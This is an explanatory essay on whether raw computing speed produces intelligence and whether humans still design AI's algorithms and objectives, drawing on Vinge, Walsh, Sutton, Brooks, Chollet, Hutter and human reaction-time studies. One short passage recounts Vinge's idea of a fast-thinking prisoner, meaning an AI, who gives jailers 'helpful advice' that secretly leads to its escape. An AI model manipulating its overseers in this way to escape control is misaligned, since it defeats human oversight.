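# Whether computing speed alone produces intelligence, and whether humans still design AI's algorithms and set its goals

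## The argument and the terms it uses

A common objection to machine intelligence is that a computer only carries out simple operations very fast, and that people write the procedures it follows and decide what it should aim at. The objection is almost as old as the idea of a general-purpose computer. Ada Lovelace made a version of it in 1843, in her notes on Charles Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine. Today it comes up in disputes over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could match people across most mental work (usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and over how much of what AI systems do is the work of their engineers.

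Machine learning has made it harder to assess the objection that humans still design AI's algorithms. Most current AI systems come from programs that adjust a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit examples, so nobody writes the finished procedure line by line. Researchers also use programs to search for better learning procedures. Proponents of the objection reply that somebody still had to set up the search.

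### Four claims

Spelled out, the objection makes four claims:

- The speed claim: carrying out operations faster does not by itself give a machine general intelligence.
- The design claim: people design the algorithms.
- The goals claim: people set the objectives.
- The automation claim: programs that design algorithms leave the human part in place, because people build those programs and tell them what to look for.

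People who argue for one of these claims often shift to another. In *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast*, an article in the online magazine Mind Matters, two computers try to solve x + 2 = 5. A supercomputer tests only negative numbers and never finds the answer. A pocket calculator counts up from zero and finds it on the fourth try. The article credits the calculator's success to the programmer and concludes that "the only thing that can put smarts into computers is humans."

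The example supports a weak form of the speed claim, that a program that looks in the wrong place will fail however fast it runs. It doesn't support the design claim, because another computer could try several ways of searching, keep the one that reaches 3, and so arrive at the calculator's method without a person choosing it. Someone could reply that a person wrote that computer's program too, which is the automation claim and needs its own argument.

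The article connects arithmetic to human-level ability through the halting problem, the proven fact that no single program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. It argues that general solutions to understanding language, driving and recognizing images all run into this limit. This step seems weak because the theorem rules out a procedure that is right in every case, and people have no such procedure either.

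Each claim can be true while another is false. If someone wrote a simple search program and faster machines took it from poor results to general competence with no change to the code, the design claim would hold and the speed claim would fail. Chess is a partial example. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) notes that brute-force search can largely handle the game, but declines to guess what else simple algorithms on powerful machines might achieve. If a program on a modest machine found a learning procedure no person had thought of, working to a test that a person wrote, the speed and goals claims would hold and the design claim, taken literally, would fail. The automation claim may still hold in that case, since a person chose the test. The goals claim can be the only one to fail if a person writes the learning procedure but leaves another model to decide what to reward. Someone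 could also accept the design and goals claims for every system built so far while rejecting the automation claim for later ones.

The claims are compatible with machines being intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) accepted that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess, and he credited improvements in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) to people's hard work. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He disputed the idea that runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence would follow, and he thought people might have to program much of that intelligence "painfully" themselves.

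### Speed, compute and the order of the work

A machine's speed is the number of basic operations it performs per second. Compute is the total number of operations used to train or run a system. A processor that does a trillion operations a second for a thousand seconds performs 10¹⁵ operations. A processor that does a billion a second takes about eleven and a half days to perform the same number. If both run the same program on the same data, they produce the same result.

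Speed alone, then, changes only when the answer arrives. It matters in practice because people work to deadlines. In the same time, a faster machine can do more computation, which lets a program learn from more examples or check more candidate answers. Some of this computation happens after training, while the system works on a question, and researchers call it test-time compute.

A machine can reach a trillion operations a second by making each step quicker or by doing many steps at once. Recent machine learning has relied mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many steps at once. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of steps. A stack of easy puzzles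 and one hard puzzle may take the same total compute, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from splitting a job among processors. If a fraction *s* of the job has to run in sequence and *N* processors share the rest, the job runs 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times faster. With a tenth of the work in sequence, a thousand processors make the job 9.9 times faster, and adding more can't make it more than 10 times faster.

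Liu and colleagues argue that much of what people want from AI, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning over many steps, contains long chains of this kind. They define a problem as parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly (as a power of the logarithm) with the size of the input, and as inherently serial otherwise. A single pass through a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can solve only parallel problems. If the model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, it gains sequential steps and can solve problems that a single pass cannot.

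The argument rests on an unproven conjecture, which most complexity theorists believe, that some problems solvable in reasonable time are inherently serial. It also concerns the worst case, and an approximate parallel answer may often be good enough. Even so, the claim about speed needs to distinguish between two meanings of "faster", more processors and shorter steps, because only shorter steps help on a long chain of dependent steps.

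### What people choose and what training finds

An algorithm is a definite procedure. In machine learning, the word mainly means the procedure by which a system learns. That procedure produces a model, which is a function stored as a set of numbers called parameters.

Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts photographs into ten classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a label such as "frog" or "truck". The engineer trains the program on 50,000 of them and keeps the other 10,000 for checking. A computer represents each picture as 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. One of the simplest usable models computes a score for each class by multiplying each number by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. The weights and constants for all ten classes total 30,730 parameters. A fixed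 formula then turns the ten scores into ten probabilities that add up to 1.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Feed in a picture, say of a frog, and compute the ten probabilities. If all the parameters start at zero, every class gets 0.1.
2. Compute the loss, a number for how wrong the output was. The usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.
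3. Work out, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. This is the gradient. For a weight in this model it equals (*p* − *y*) × *x*, where *x* is the pixel value, *p* is the probability of the class, and *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
4. Move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

If a pixel has a value of 0.5, the weight from that pixel to "frog" has a gradient of (0.1 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.45. With a step size of 0.01, that weight rises by 0.0045, and the weights from the same pixel to the nine other classes each fall by 0.0005. After many such adjustments, over thousands of pictures, the weights encode whatever regularities in colour and position help to separate frogs from trucks.

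Practical systems put many layers between the pixels and the scores, but they use the same loop, which can be very quick. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a training method that reaches that accuracy on pictures kept back from training. Andrej Karpathy reported the same accuracy for humans in 2011. The winner of an earlier speed competition needed the equivalent of about 32 seconds on the same type of chip. Because the chip is the same in this comparison, the difference came from the method.

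| Part | In the example | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 50,000 pictures with labels | People collected and labelled them |
| Form of the model | A weighted sum for each class | A person chose it |
| Objective | The loss, which training lowers | A person chose it |
| Learning algorithm | The gradient step and its size | A person chose it |
| Parameters | 30,730 weights and constants | The procedure found them |
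| Evaluator | Share of the 10,000 kept-back pictures sorted correctly | A person chose it |

The design claim is therefore true of the photograph sorter if "algorithm" means the learning procedure, but false if it means the rule for telling a frog from a truck, because nobody wrote that rule. A person did fix the search space, the set of rules the procedure could reach, which here is every possible setting of those 30,730 numbers. If no weighted sum of pixels separates frogs from trucks well, more training will not help.

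The table also lists an objective and an evaluator. An objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. An evaluator is whatever scores the candidates, such as a test, a measurement, a person or another model. The engineer cares about correct labels but trains on the loss, because a tiny change to one weight usually changes no labels, so accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The loss is therefore a stand-in for correct labels, and even accuracy on the kept-back pictures is a stand-in for accuracy on photographs that nobody has taken yet. The goals claim is that people write the objective. It doesn't cover whether the finished model pursues what they meant by it.

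Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes the same loop in more general terms. A task presents a situation, a program responds, the task returns a score and feedback, and a learning system uses the feedback to produce a better program. This description also covers reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward to raise instead of a loss to lower. Chollet calls the learner the "intelligent system" and its frozen output the "skill program", and he attributes intelligence only to the learner. When an engineer writes a solution by hand, the intelligence is the engineer's. In his view, a machine that learns may be intelligent, but exposure to data does not guarantee it.

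### Two definitions of intelligence

How much the speed claim matters depends on what counts as intelligence. Legg and Hutter drew on psychologists' definitions to propose their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. The rewards come from the environment and define the goal. An agent's overall score is the sum of its expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves its weight. Nobody can compute the sum exactly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting.

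This measure does not include speed. Agent and environment take turns, so an agent that needs a year for each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a microsecond. Legg and Hutter consider adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". Speed can still affect the score indirectly. If a faster machine can finish a search that a slower one could not finish in time, the extra success counts in full. Legg and Hutter would call even an impossibly large look-up table of ready-made answers intelligent if it succeeded across enough environments.

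Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, over some range of tasks. Each task adds to the score roughly the skill reached, multiplied by how much the test situations differ from the practice ones, and divided by the sum of built-in knowledge and experience. A table that contains all the answers from the start scores close to zero because it has acquired no new skill. Similarly, unlimited training data can raise a system's skill at one video game without making it any better at the next.

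The formula discounts knowledge and data but not computation, which Chollet mentions only as a kind of efficiency that others might add. Computation became an issue with the puzzle test he built on the definition, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best single entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries pooled together solved 49%, mostly by having programs try huge numbers of candidate rules. The paper treats that as a flaw in the test. Since the second version, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, has reported cost as well as scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also counts the moves a system needs in an unfamiliar environment, explicitly to penalize "brute-forcing". But the count doesn't penalize a system for working through millions of possibilities between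 moves.

Both definitions give a very low rating to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Legg and Hutter's does so because the machine could only play chess, and Chollet's because its skill came from its builders. The definitions disagree about a machine that succeeds at almost everything through enormous search or an enormous store of examples. Two people could accept every measurement of such a machine and still disagree about whether it was intelligent, so the dispute over the speed claim is partly about what "intelligence" means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of AGI and identifies a risk in each kind. Definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already pass, while Chollet's may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Neither definition settles how much more a faster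 machine could do.

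## The case that speed alone does not produce intelligence

The best-known argument that extra speed would do little is a thought experiment by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" By "singularity" he meant the point at which intelligence greater than ours appears and the usual ways of predicting the future stop working.

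In 2016, Walsh challenged believers in a singularity, who had argued that silicon already works faster than brain cells and that its advantage doubles every two years or so. He answered that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not be able to replace. In his later book *2062*, from which Scroll.in published an extract, he argues that a dog with a faster brain would dream of squirrels and sticks sooner, but still couldn't talk or write a sonnet because it has no complex language.

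Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Pinker supported this with a list of failed predictions, such as domed cities and commuting by jet pack. These failures are a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but they do not bear specifically on processors. Pinker did not object to the idea that calculation can produce thought. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) praised Thomas Hobbes's claim that reasoning is a kind of reckoning and held that Alan Turing's work on computation had vindicated it.

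Walsh used the dog argument and still expected machines to overtake people. Vinge used it to mark a limit to what he called "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that only runs faster. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast he based largely on the steady improvement of hardware.

Vinge thought that even "weak superhumanity", or faster thinking alone, would be dangerous. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has about 19,000 years to plan for every week outside, and would in time offer them "helpful advice" that led to the prisoner's escape. "Strong superhumanity" would take a better mind, and Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind suggests that speed doesn't produce one. He added that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up.

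### What a faster machine computes

A faster machine running the same program only gives the same answers sooner, so the extra speed matters when there is a deadline. If a program needs *T* steps for some input, a machine that performs *v* steps a second meets a deadline of *D* seconds only when *T* is no more than *v* × *D*. A higher *v* lets the program answer more inputs in time.

Speed can change the result of a program that runs until a time limit. A chess program that searches this way may choose a better move on a faster machine, but a slower machine would choose the same move given proportionally more time. The size of the improvement depends on how fast the work grows as the program looks further ahead.

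In chess, the number of positions to examine grows very fast as a machine looks further ahead. Suppose every position offers 35 legal moves, a common estimate of the average. Looking one half-move ahead (a single move by one player) means examining 35 positions, two means 1,225, and four means about 1.5 million. A machine that can examine a million positions in the time available looks 3.9 half-moves ahead on average. A machine a thousand times faster examines a billion and looks 5.8 half-moves ahead. Whatever depth the slower machine reached, the gain is log 1000 / log 35, or about 1.9 half-moves, which is less than one extra move for each player.

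A better method can do more than a thousandfold speed-up. Once a chess program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies, a technique called alpha-beta pruning. If the program always looks at the best move first, the work grows roughly as 35 to the power of half the depth, and the same speed-up adds about 3.9 half-moves. At a depth of eight half-moves, plain search examines 2.25 trillion positions and ideally pruned search about 3 million, so a machine without pruning would have to be some 750,000 times faster to keep up. Real programs order moves imperfectly and gain less, and tests that swap chess engines between old and new hardware show that both speed and method have contributed to stronger play.

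Searching every subset of a list is another case. Someone choosing which of *n* projects to fund has 2ⁿ combinations to consider. At a billion combinations a second, a machine gets through all the subsets of 30 projects in about a second. A machine a thousand times faster gets through the subsets of 40 in about the same time. If speed doubles every two years, that thousandfold gain takes twenty years and adds ten projects. The faster machine would still need about 40 billion years for 100 projects.

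Many useful jobs scale much better. If a program finds duplicates in a list of names by comparing every pair, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. A thousandfold speed-up lets the same program handle a list about 32 times as long in the same time, which could be enough to go from one hospital's records to a whole region's.

| Task | How the work grows | What a thousandfold speed-up adds in the same time |
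|---|---|---|
| Reading a list once | *n* | A list 1,000 times as long |
| Comparing every pair in a list | *n*² | A list about 32 times as long |
| Chess, ideal pruning | 35^(*d*/2) | About 3.9 half-moves |
| Chess, plain search | 35^*d* | About 1.9 half-moves |
| Trying every subset | 2ⁿ | About 10 items |

### Whether hard problems keep machines weak

Walsh extends these calculations to intelligence in general with an argument from computational complexity. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems the work grows so fast that, as Walsh puts it, "even exponential improvements are no match". Others, such as the halting problem, have no general solution at any speed. Walsh grants that much of the theory concerns the worst case, and that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. He adds that heuristics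 have limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence won't be able to find good approximate answers to some problems.

In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of AI's disappointing progress on the "combinatorial explosion". Programs that worked in small demonstrations failed once the number of possibilities grew. British support for AI research shrank afterwards. The technology writer Ramez Naam later made a similar argument about chemistry. He pointed out that chemists can buy trillions of times more computing per dollar than they could in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required rises so steeply with their size.

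The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He accepts the theorems but argues that they have little bearing on useful ability. His main example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method for such problems avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Checking every possible tour of just 20 cities, at a billion tours a second, would take nearly two years. Yet programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

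Programs manage this by giving up things that a practical user rarely needs. Gwern lists several, including a guarantee for the worst possible input, a method that works on every kind of input, an exactly optimal answer, and the problem as originally posed. For example, a warehouse owner whose robots navigate badly can make the problem easier by painting lines on the floor. Naam had named protein folding as a problem with exponentially hard cases. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating how they fold. It had learned from known structures, so it could use regularities in the proteins that actually exist. Chess and Go also have the combinatorial explosion that worried Lighthill, and machines surpassed the best human players at both years ago.

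The limits set by complexity theory apply to people too, which seems to answer the claim that they will hold machines near the human level. In a passage quoted by Gwern, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that a machine would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours to outdo us. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, similarly replies to Walsh that nobody requires a superintelligence to solve undecidable problems, and that solvable ones exist at every level of difficulty. His suggestion that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits is weaker, because a quantum computer can't decide the halting problem either, and researchers know of no fast quantum method for NP-hard problems.

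But most of the items on Gwern's list are changes of method. In the travelling salesman case, a better procedure achieved what no plausible increase in speed could have. So the reply defeats one of Walsh's arguments but somewhat supports the other, because it gives no reason to think that a dog would become more intelligent by thinking faster.

Two of Gwern's points do bear on speed. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as how long each step takes on a real machine. Careful code and specialised chips can cut that time by several orders of magnitude, which allows much larger problems to be solved if the work grows slowly with problem size. He also argues that a small advantage on each task may have large consequences. In 2016 the best chess engine was rated about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, probably the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. The standard rating formula gives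 the engine an expected score of 94% per game. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. So two extra half-moves of search might matter a lot in a contest, even though they look like a small gain from a machine a thousand times faster.

### Mental speed and test scores in people

*Binet's Error* describes a theory from psychologists about human intelligence that is nearly the opposite of the dog argument. According to the theory, everyone runs essentially the same mental program on simple tasks, and people with faster processors finish sooner. The extra speed also helps with every other kind of thinking, which would explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

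People with faster reactions do score higher on intelligence tests, on average. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people aged about 30, 50 and 69 in the west of Scotland. In the simple task, people pressed a button whenever a zero appeared. In the four-choice task, they pressed the button that matched the digit on the screen. Depending on age, the correlation between reaction time and score on a general intelligence test ran from −0.27 to −0.32 for the simple task and from −0.44 to −0.53 for the four-choice task. The correlations are negative because shorter times went with higher scores. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in scores associated with reaction time, which is 7 to 10% for the simple task and 19 to 28% for the four-choice task.

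People had ten minutes to answer the intelligence test's 65 questions, so the time limit could explain part of the correlation. Yampolskiy uses time limits to defend speed, arguing that because most IQ tests are timed, a faster mind would get a higher IQ, at least as we measure it now.

Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, tried to remove the effect of time pressure. They gave 200 people, most of them university students, a timed reasoning test and a reaction task with one, two or four possible positions for a signal. They estimated the effect of time pressure from the questions that people failed to reach. Removing it weakened the correlation between reaction time and reasoning only from −.42 to −.32. They then split reaction time into a basic part, common to all three versions of the task, and a part that grew with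 the number of choices. The basic part was almost unrelated to reasoning (−.07), but the part that grew with the choices was clearly related (−.48). Basic quickness doesn't seem to matter for reasoning, but handling more complicated decisions efficiently might.

On hard problems without a time limit, the pattern reverses. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed 1,176 people who had worked through up to 24 visual puzzles of increasing difficulty. People with higher intelligence scores took less time to answer correctly on the first eight puzzles and more time on the other sixteen. High scorers get further into the test, which might have made them look slow overall, but the reversal remained when the researchers compared times puzzle by puzzle. Lucky guesses may explain some of the reversal, since a person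 who gives up and guesses right also counts as a fast solver.

All these results are correlations. They would look the same if some third feature of the brain made people both quick and good at reasoning. To test for a causal effect, researchers have to change a person's speed and see whether the test score changes too.

In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave people nicotine through the skin to speed up their mental processing. Each person took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers measured speed with a task in which people hold a short list in memory and say whether a new item was on it. They also timed the P3, an electrical brain response that follows a stimulus by roughly a third of a second or more. *Faster equals smarter*, their conference abstract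 on the same experiment, reports results for 47 participants. Nicotine shortened reaction times (p = .026) and made the P3 occur earlier (p = .010), but it had no statistically significant effect on intelligence test scores (p = .078). The researchers conclude that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence and that structural properties of the brain may produce both.

This is arguably the most direct human test of the speed claim, but its evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The p-value of .078 in a sample of 47 may reflect chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. The estimated effect on test scores was 5% of the variance, not much below the 8% for reaction times. Nicotine may also be a poor stand-in for a faster processor. ScienceNordic reported that a University of Copenhagen psychologist found that people on nicotine answered faster but less accurately.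 No drug makes anyone a thousand times faster, so the experiment can't show how a mind would perform with centuries to think.

*Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* compares the theory that speed explains differences in reasoning with rival accounts based on working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind and work on at once. If those accounts are right, the closest equivalent in a computer would be a larger workspace rather than a faster clock. Researchers haven't settled the matter, partly because a quicker mind may be able to hold more items in working memory by refreshing them before they fade.

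### Slow neurons

Brains are the clearest evidence that intelligence doesn't need fast parts. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to do anything, while a person can recognise a picture or a word in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do such tasks in fewer than about a hundred consecutive steps, which became known as the 100-step limit. A three-gigahertz processor goes through about 15 million cycles during one five-millisecond step by a neuron.

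The brain makes up for this with about 86 billion neurons working in parallel. The limit therefore counts against the idea that intelligence comes from quick steps, but not against the idea that it takes a lot of total computation. It also applies only to things people do in a moment. Someone who spends an afternoon on a proof goes through far more than a hundred steps, and Feldman and Ballard give no reason to think that more neurons could cut the afternoon to half a second.

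Comparisons between species also suggest that speed alone does not produce intelligence. Gwern puts a house mouse at 71 million neurons, a cat at 760 million and a person at 113 times as many as the cat. A person's greater ability came with more neurons in a different arrangement, not with neurons that fire a hundred times faster. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* notes that human progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the "cycle speed of the processors involved" stayed the same. Language, writing and larger populations presumably caused much of that acceleration.

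### How far the dog argument reaches

Yampolskiy's main reply to the dog argument is that almost any system improves with more memory, a faster processor, sharper sensors or a better network connection. His example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so with enough extra speed. He concedes that adding resources isn't self-improvement, because a system that receives more memory is no better at designing memory.

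The example is correct, but a 286 is a general-purpose machine, so anyone can load a speech program onto it, whereas nobody can load a chess program into a dog. Speed then lets the speech program keep up with the speaker. Without a suitable program, even a faster 286 would be useless for speech, just as the dog is useless for chess.

Yampolskiy also questions whether the dog would fail. People have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and some people missing much of their brain tissue have had nearly normal abilities. He says a dog's neural network is much like ours, so a dog might play a decent game after thousands of years of training. He regards the argument as speculation until someone can test it on an accurate simulation of a dog. That seems right, but I'd put little weight on the possibility that the dog would succeed, since dogs already live for a decade or more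 among people who talk to them all day, and none has learned to hold a conversation.

The reply does bring out that a dog learns, which is easy to miss in the thought experiment. More running time can give a learner new skills even if its learning procedure stays the same. Vinge's dog gets a thousand years of living, and so a thousand years of experience. If its brain sped up but its surroundings did not, the dog would get no more experience than before and would just wait longer between events. Walsh's point about experience applies to that dog, and to any machine that has to learn from events it cannot speed up, such as clinical trials. It applies much less to a machine that learns from stored text or simulated games, because a faster computer can get through those faster. Walsh himself says that recent gains in deep learning came largely from bigger data sets and deeper networks, which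 needed more processing power.

The dog example shows only that some systems level off. Past a certain point, more running time adds nothing on a given task, and a faster machine only reaches that point sooner. The example persuades because most people find it obvious that a dog's chess would level off near zero, but it doesn't follow that every system levels off so low. A person who knows the rules of chess, has a library and never gets tired will play poorly if given ten minutes. Given ten years, the same person may become a strong player, with no change to their brain except what it learned.

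The argument is therefore much weaker against a system that already has some general ability, meaning it can break a new problem into parts, notice its own mistakes and keep what it learns. Extra steps can give such a system new skills as well as quicker answers. Vinge saw this, which is why his fast human prisoner escapes and his fast dog doesn't. Even so, the prisoner might reach a limit that more thinking time could not overcome, and neither thought experiment shows where that limit is.

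Researchers can look for the ceiling in an actual AI system by giving it more computation and measuring whether its results keep improving. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks seventy years of AI research show that the improvement continues much longer than most researchers expected.

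## The case that more computation does most of the work

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods using growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a typical research project is short, so researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never improve. On a fixed machine, the quickest way to improve a program is to build in expert knowledge. Sutton says this always helps at first, but in the long run the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use later, much larger computers.

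His first example is Deep Blue, which relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, teams that built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their programs lost to teams whose statistical programs did far more computation. Vision researchers dropped their hand-designed edge detectors once neural networks could learn better features from pictures.

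In all four fields, people changed the method as well as the machine. A speech program made of hand-written rules would gain little from a modern computer, because it has no way to use the extra operations. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows, and he wants people to build only those. Good solutions are still necessary, but he writes that the search for them "should be by our methods, not by us". This contradicts much of the claim that humans still design AI's algorithms, although people still write the methods. Sutton picked his examples with hindsight and doesn't count the general methods that failed despite more computation.

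The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied six days later that the human work had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, then the leading image classifiers, can recognise an object anywhere in the frame because people designed their early layers to treat all positions alike. People also label the training pictures, choose the structure of each network and design special chips to run it. Brooks calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand". He mentions a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red, but the colour a camera records depends on the light, and the network hadn't learned to correct for that from tens of millions of pictures. If people fix this by collecting and labelling many more pictures, Brooks says, they are still building the knowledge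 in.

Some of Brooks's reply now looks wrong. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough pictures. Brooks also said that most problems need their own network design, but transformers now handle text, images and sound. He worried that computing power would run short, which hasn't happened so far. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. But people invented the transformer and collected the pictures, so Brooks is still right that a full account has to include their work.

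Sutton has since questioned whether large language models follow his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel told him that people use the essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton answered that such models do use massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expects that systems that learn from the results of their own actions will overtake them. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for that kind of learning, and pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions, whereas it has to learn about the physical world from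 experience.

In the same interview, Sutton gave people more credit than he did in his essay. Asked why some networks cope well with new situations, he said, "Humans did it." In his view, gradient descent (the training loop described earlier) finds a solution to the problems it is given, but nothing in it favours solutions that carry over to new problems, so researchers adjust the system until it happens to find one that does. He also said the lesson was an observation about one seventy-year period and may not apply to the next seventy years.

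### Trying every program

In theory, a method that uses no knowledge of a problem can solve it within a constant factor of the time the best specialised program takes. Leonid Levin found such a method while working on the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's ideas about measuring information by the length of programs. He published it in 1973, and it is now called Levin search or universal search.

*Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the idea with factoring, the problem of finding whole numbers that divide a given number. Given a list of all possible programs, a computer spends half the available time running the first, a quarter running the second, an eighth running the third, and so on, until one outputs a factor. Most of the programs are useless, but that doesn't matter, because a quick division shows whether an answer is right.

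Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version of the search that gives each program of *l* bits a fraction 1/2^*l* of the time. If the best program is *l* bits long and needs *T* steps to find and check an answer, the whole search takes at most 2^*l* × *T* steps. The multiplier 2^*l* is the same however large the number to be factored, so the search's maximum running time grows no faster than the best program's.

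The factor is enormous for any program of useful length. If a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, needs a thousand steps to reach an answer, the search may take 2¹⁰⁰ × 1,000 steps, or about 10³³, to reach the same answer. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need some 40 million years, while a machine a trillion times faster would need 21 minutes.

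But a trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so the speed-up allows for only 40 more bits, or five characters. If the best program had 140 bits and took the same thousand steps, the faster machine would again need over 40 million years.

This is a problem for the design claim in principle, because the search would find a good factoring method without anyone having thought of one. In practice, no increase in speed makes the search feasible for long programs. The bound on search time also shows roughly how much extra speed a given amount of knowledge can replace. Good programs are shorter in a language that already has short commands for the right operations. Each bit saved halves the search time, so a language that saves 40 bits helps as much as a trillionfold speed-up. A person could supply such a language, or a learning system could build one up from problems it has already solved. *AI Agents as Universal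 Task Solvers* (2025) starts from the same bound to examine whether one general solver could handle unfamiliar tasks.

Levin search also needs a quick way to check answers. Hutter points out that this rules out many problems, including reinforcement learning. He gives another method that takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves a problem, plus a fixed delay. The delay covers a search through mathematical proofs, and it roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof the search must find. He says the method does not help at all with poorly specified problems, so somebody or something must first state what counts as a solution.

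### A general agent with unlimited compute

An agent in an unfamiliar world can't check whether an action was right in the way it can check a factor. It only sees what happens next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, applies the idea of considering every program to this situation. On each turn, his theoretical agent, AIXI, does the following:

1. Consider every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and drop those that disagree with what has happened so far.
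2. Give each remaining program a weight of 1/2^*l*, where *l* is its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. For each possible plan, work out the total reward that each program would return, and average these totals using the weights.
4. Carry out the first action of the best plan, then start again with the new observation.

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight, which makes it 80% likely and the longer 20% likely. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the longer one, the right button gives 10 and the left gives nothing. If AIXI counts only the next reward, the average is 0.8 for the left button and 2 for the right, so it presses the right. If it gets nothing, it rules out the longer program and presses the left button from then on.

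AIXI's definition takes a few lines and contains nothing about chess, language or driving. Hutter argues that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If he is right, general intelligence needs almost no design beyond this definition when compute is unlimited. This claim goes much further than Sutton's, because AIXI doesn't need a clever way to learn.

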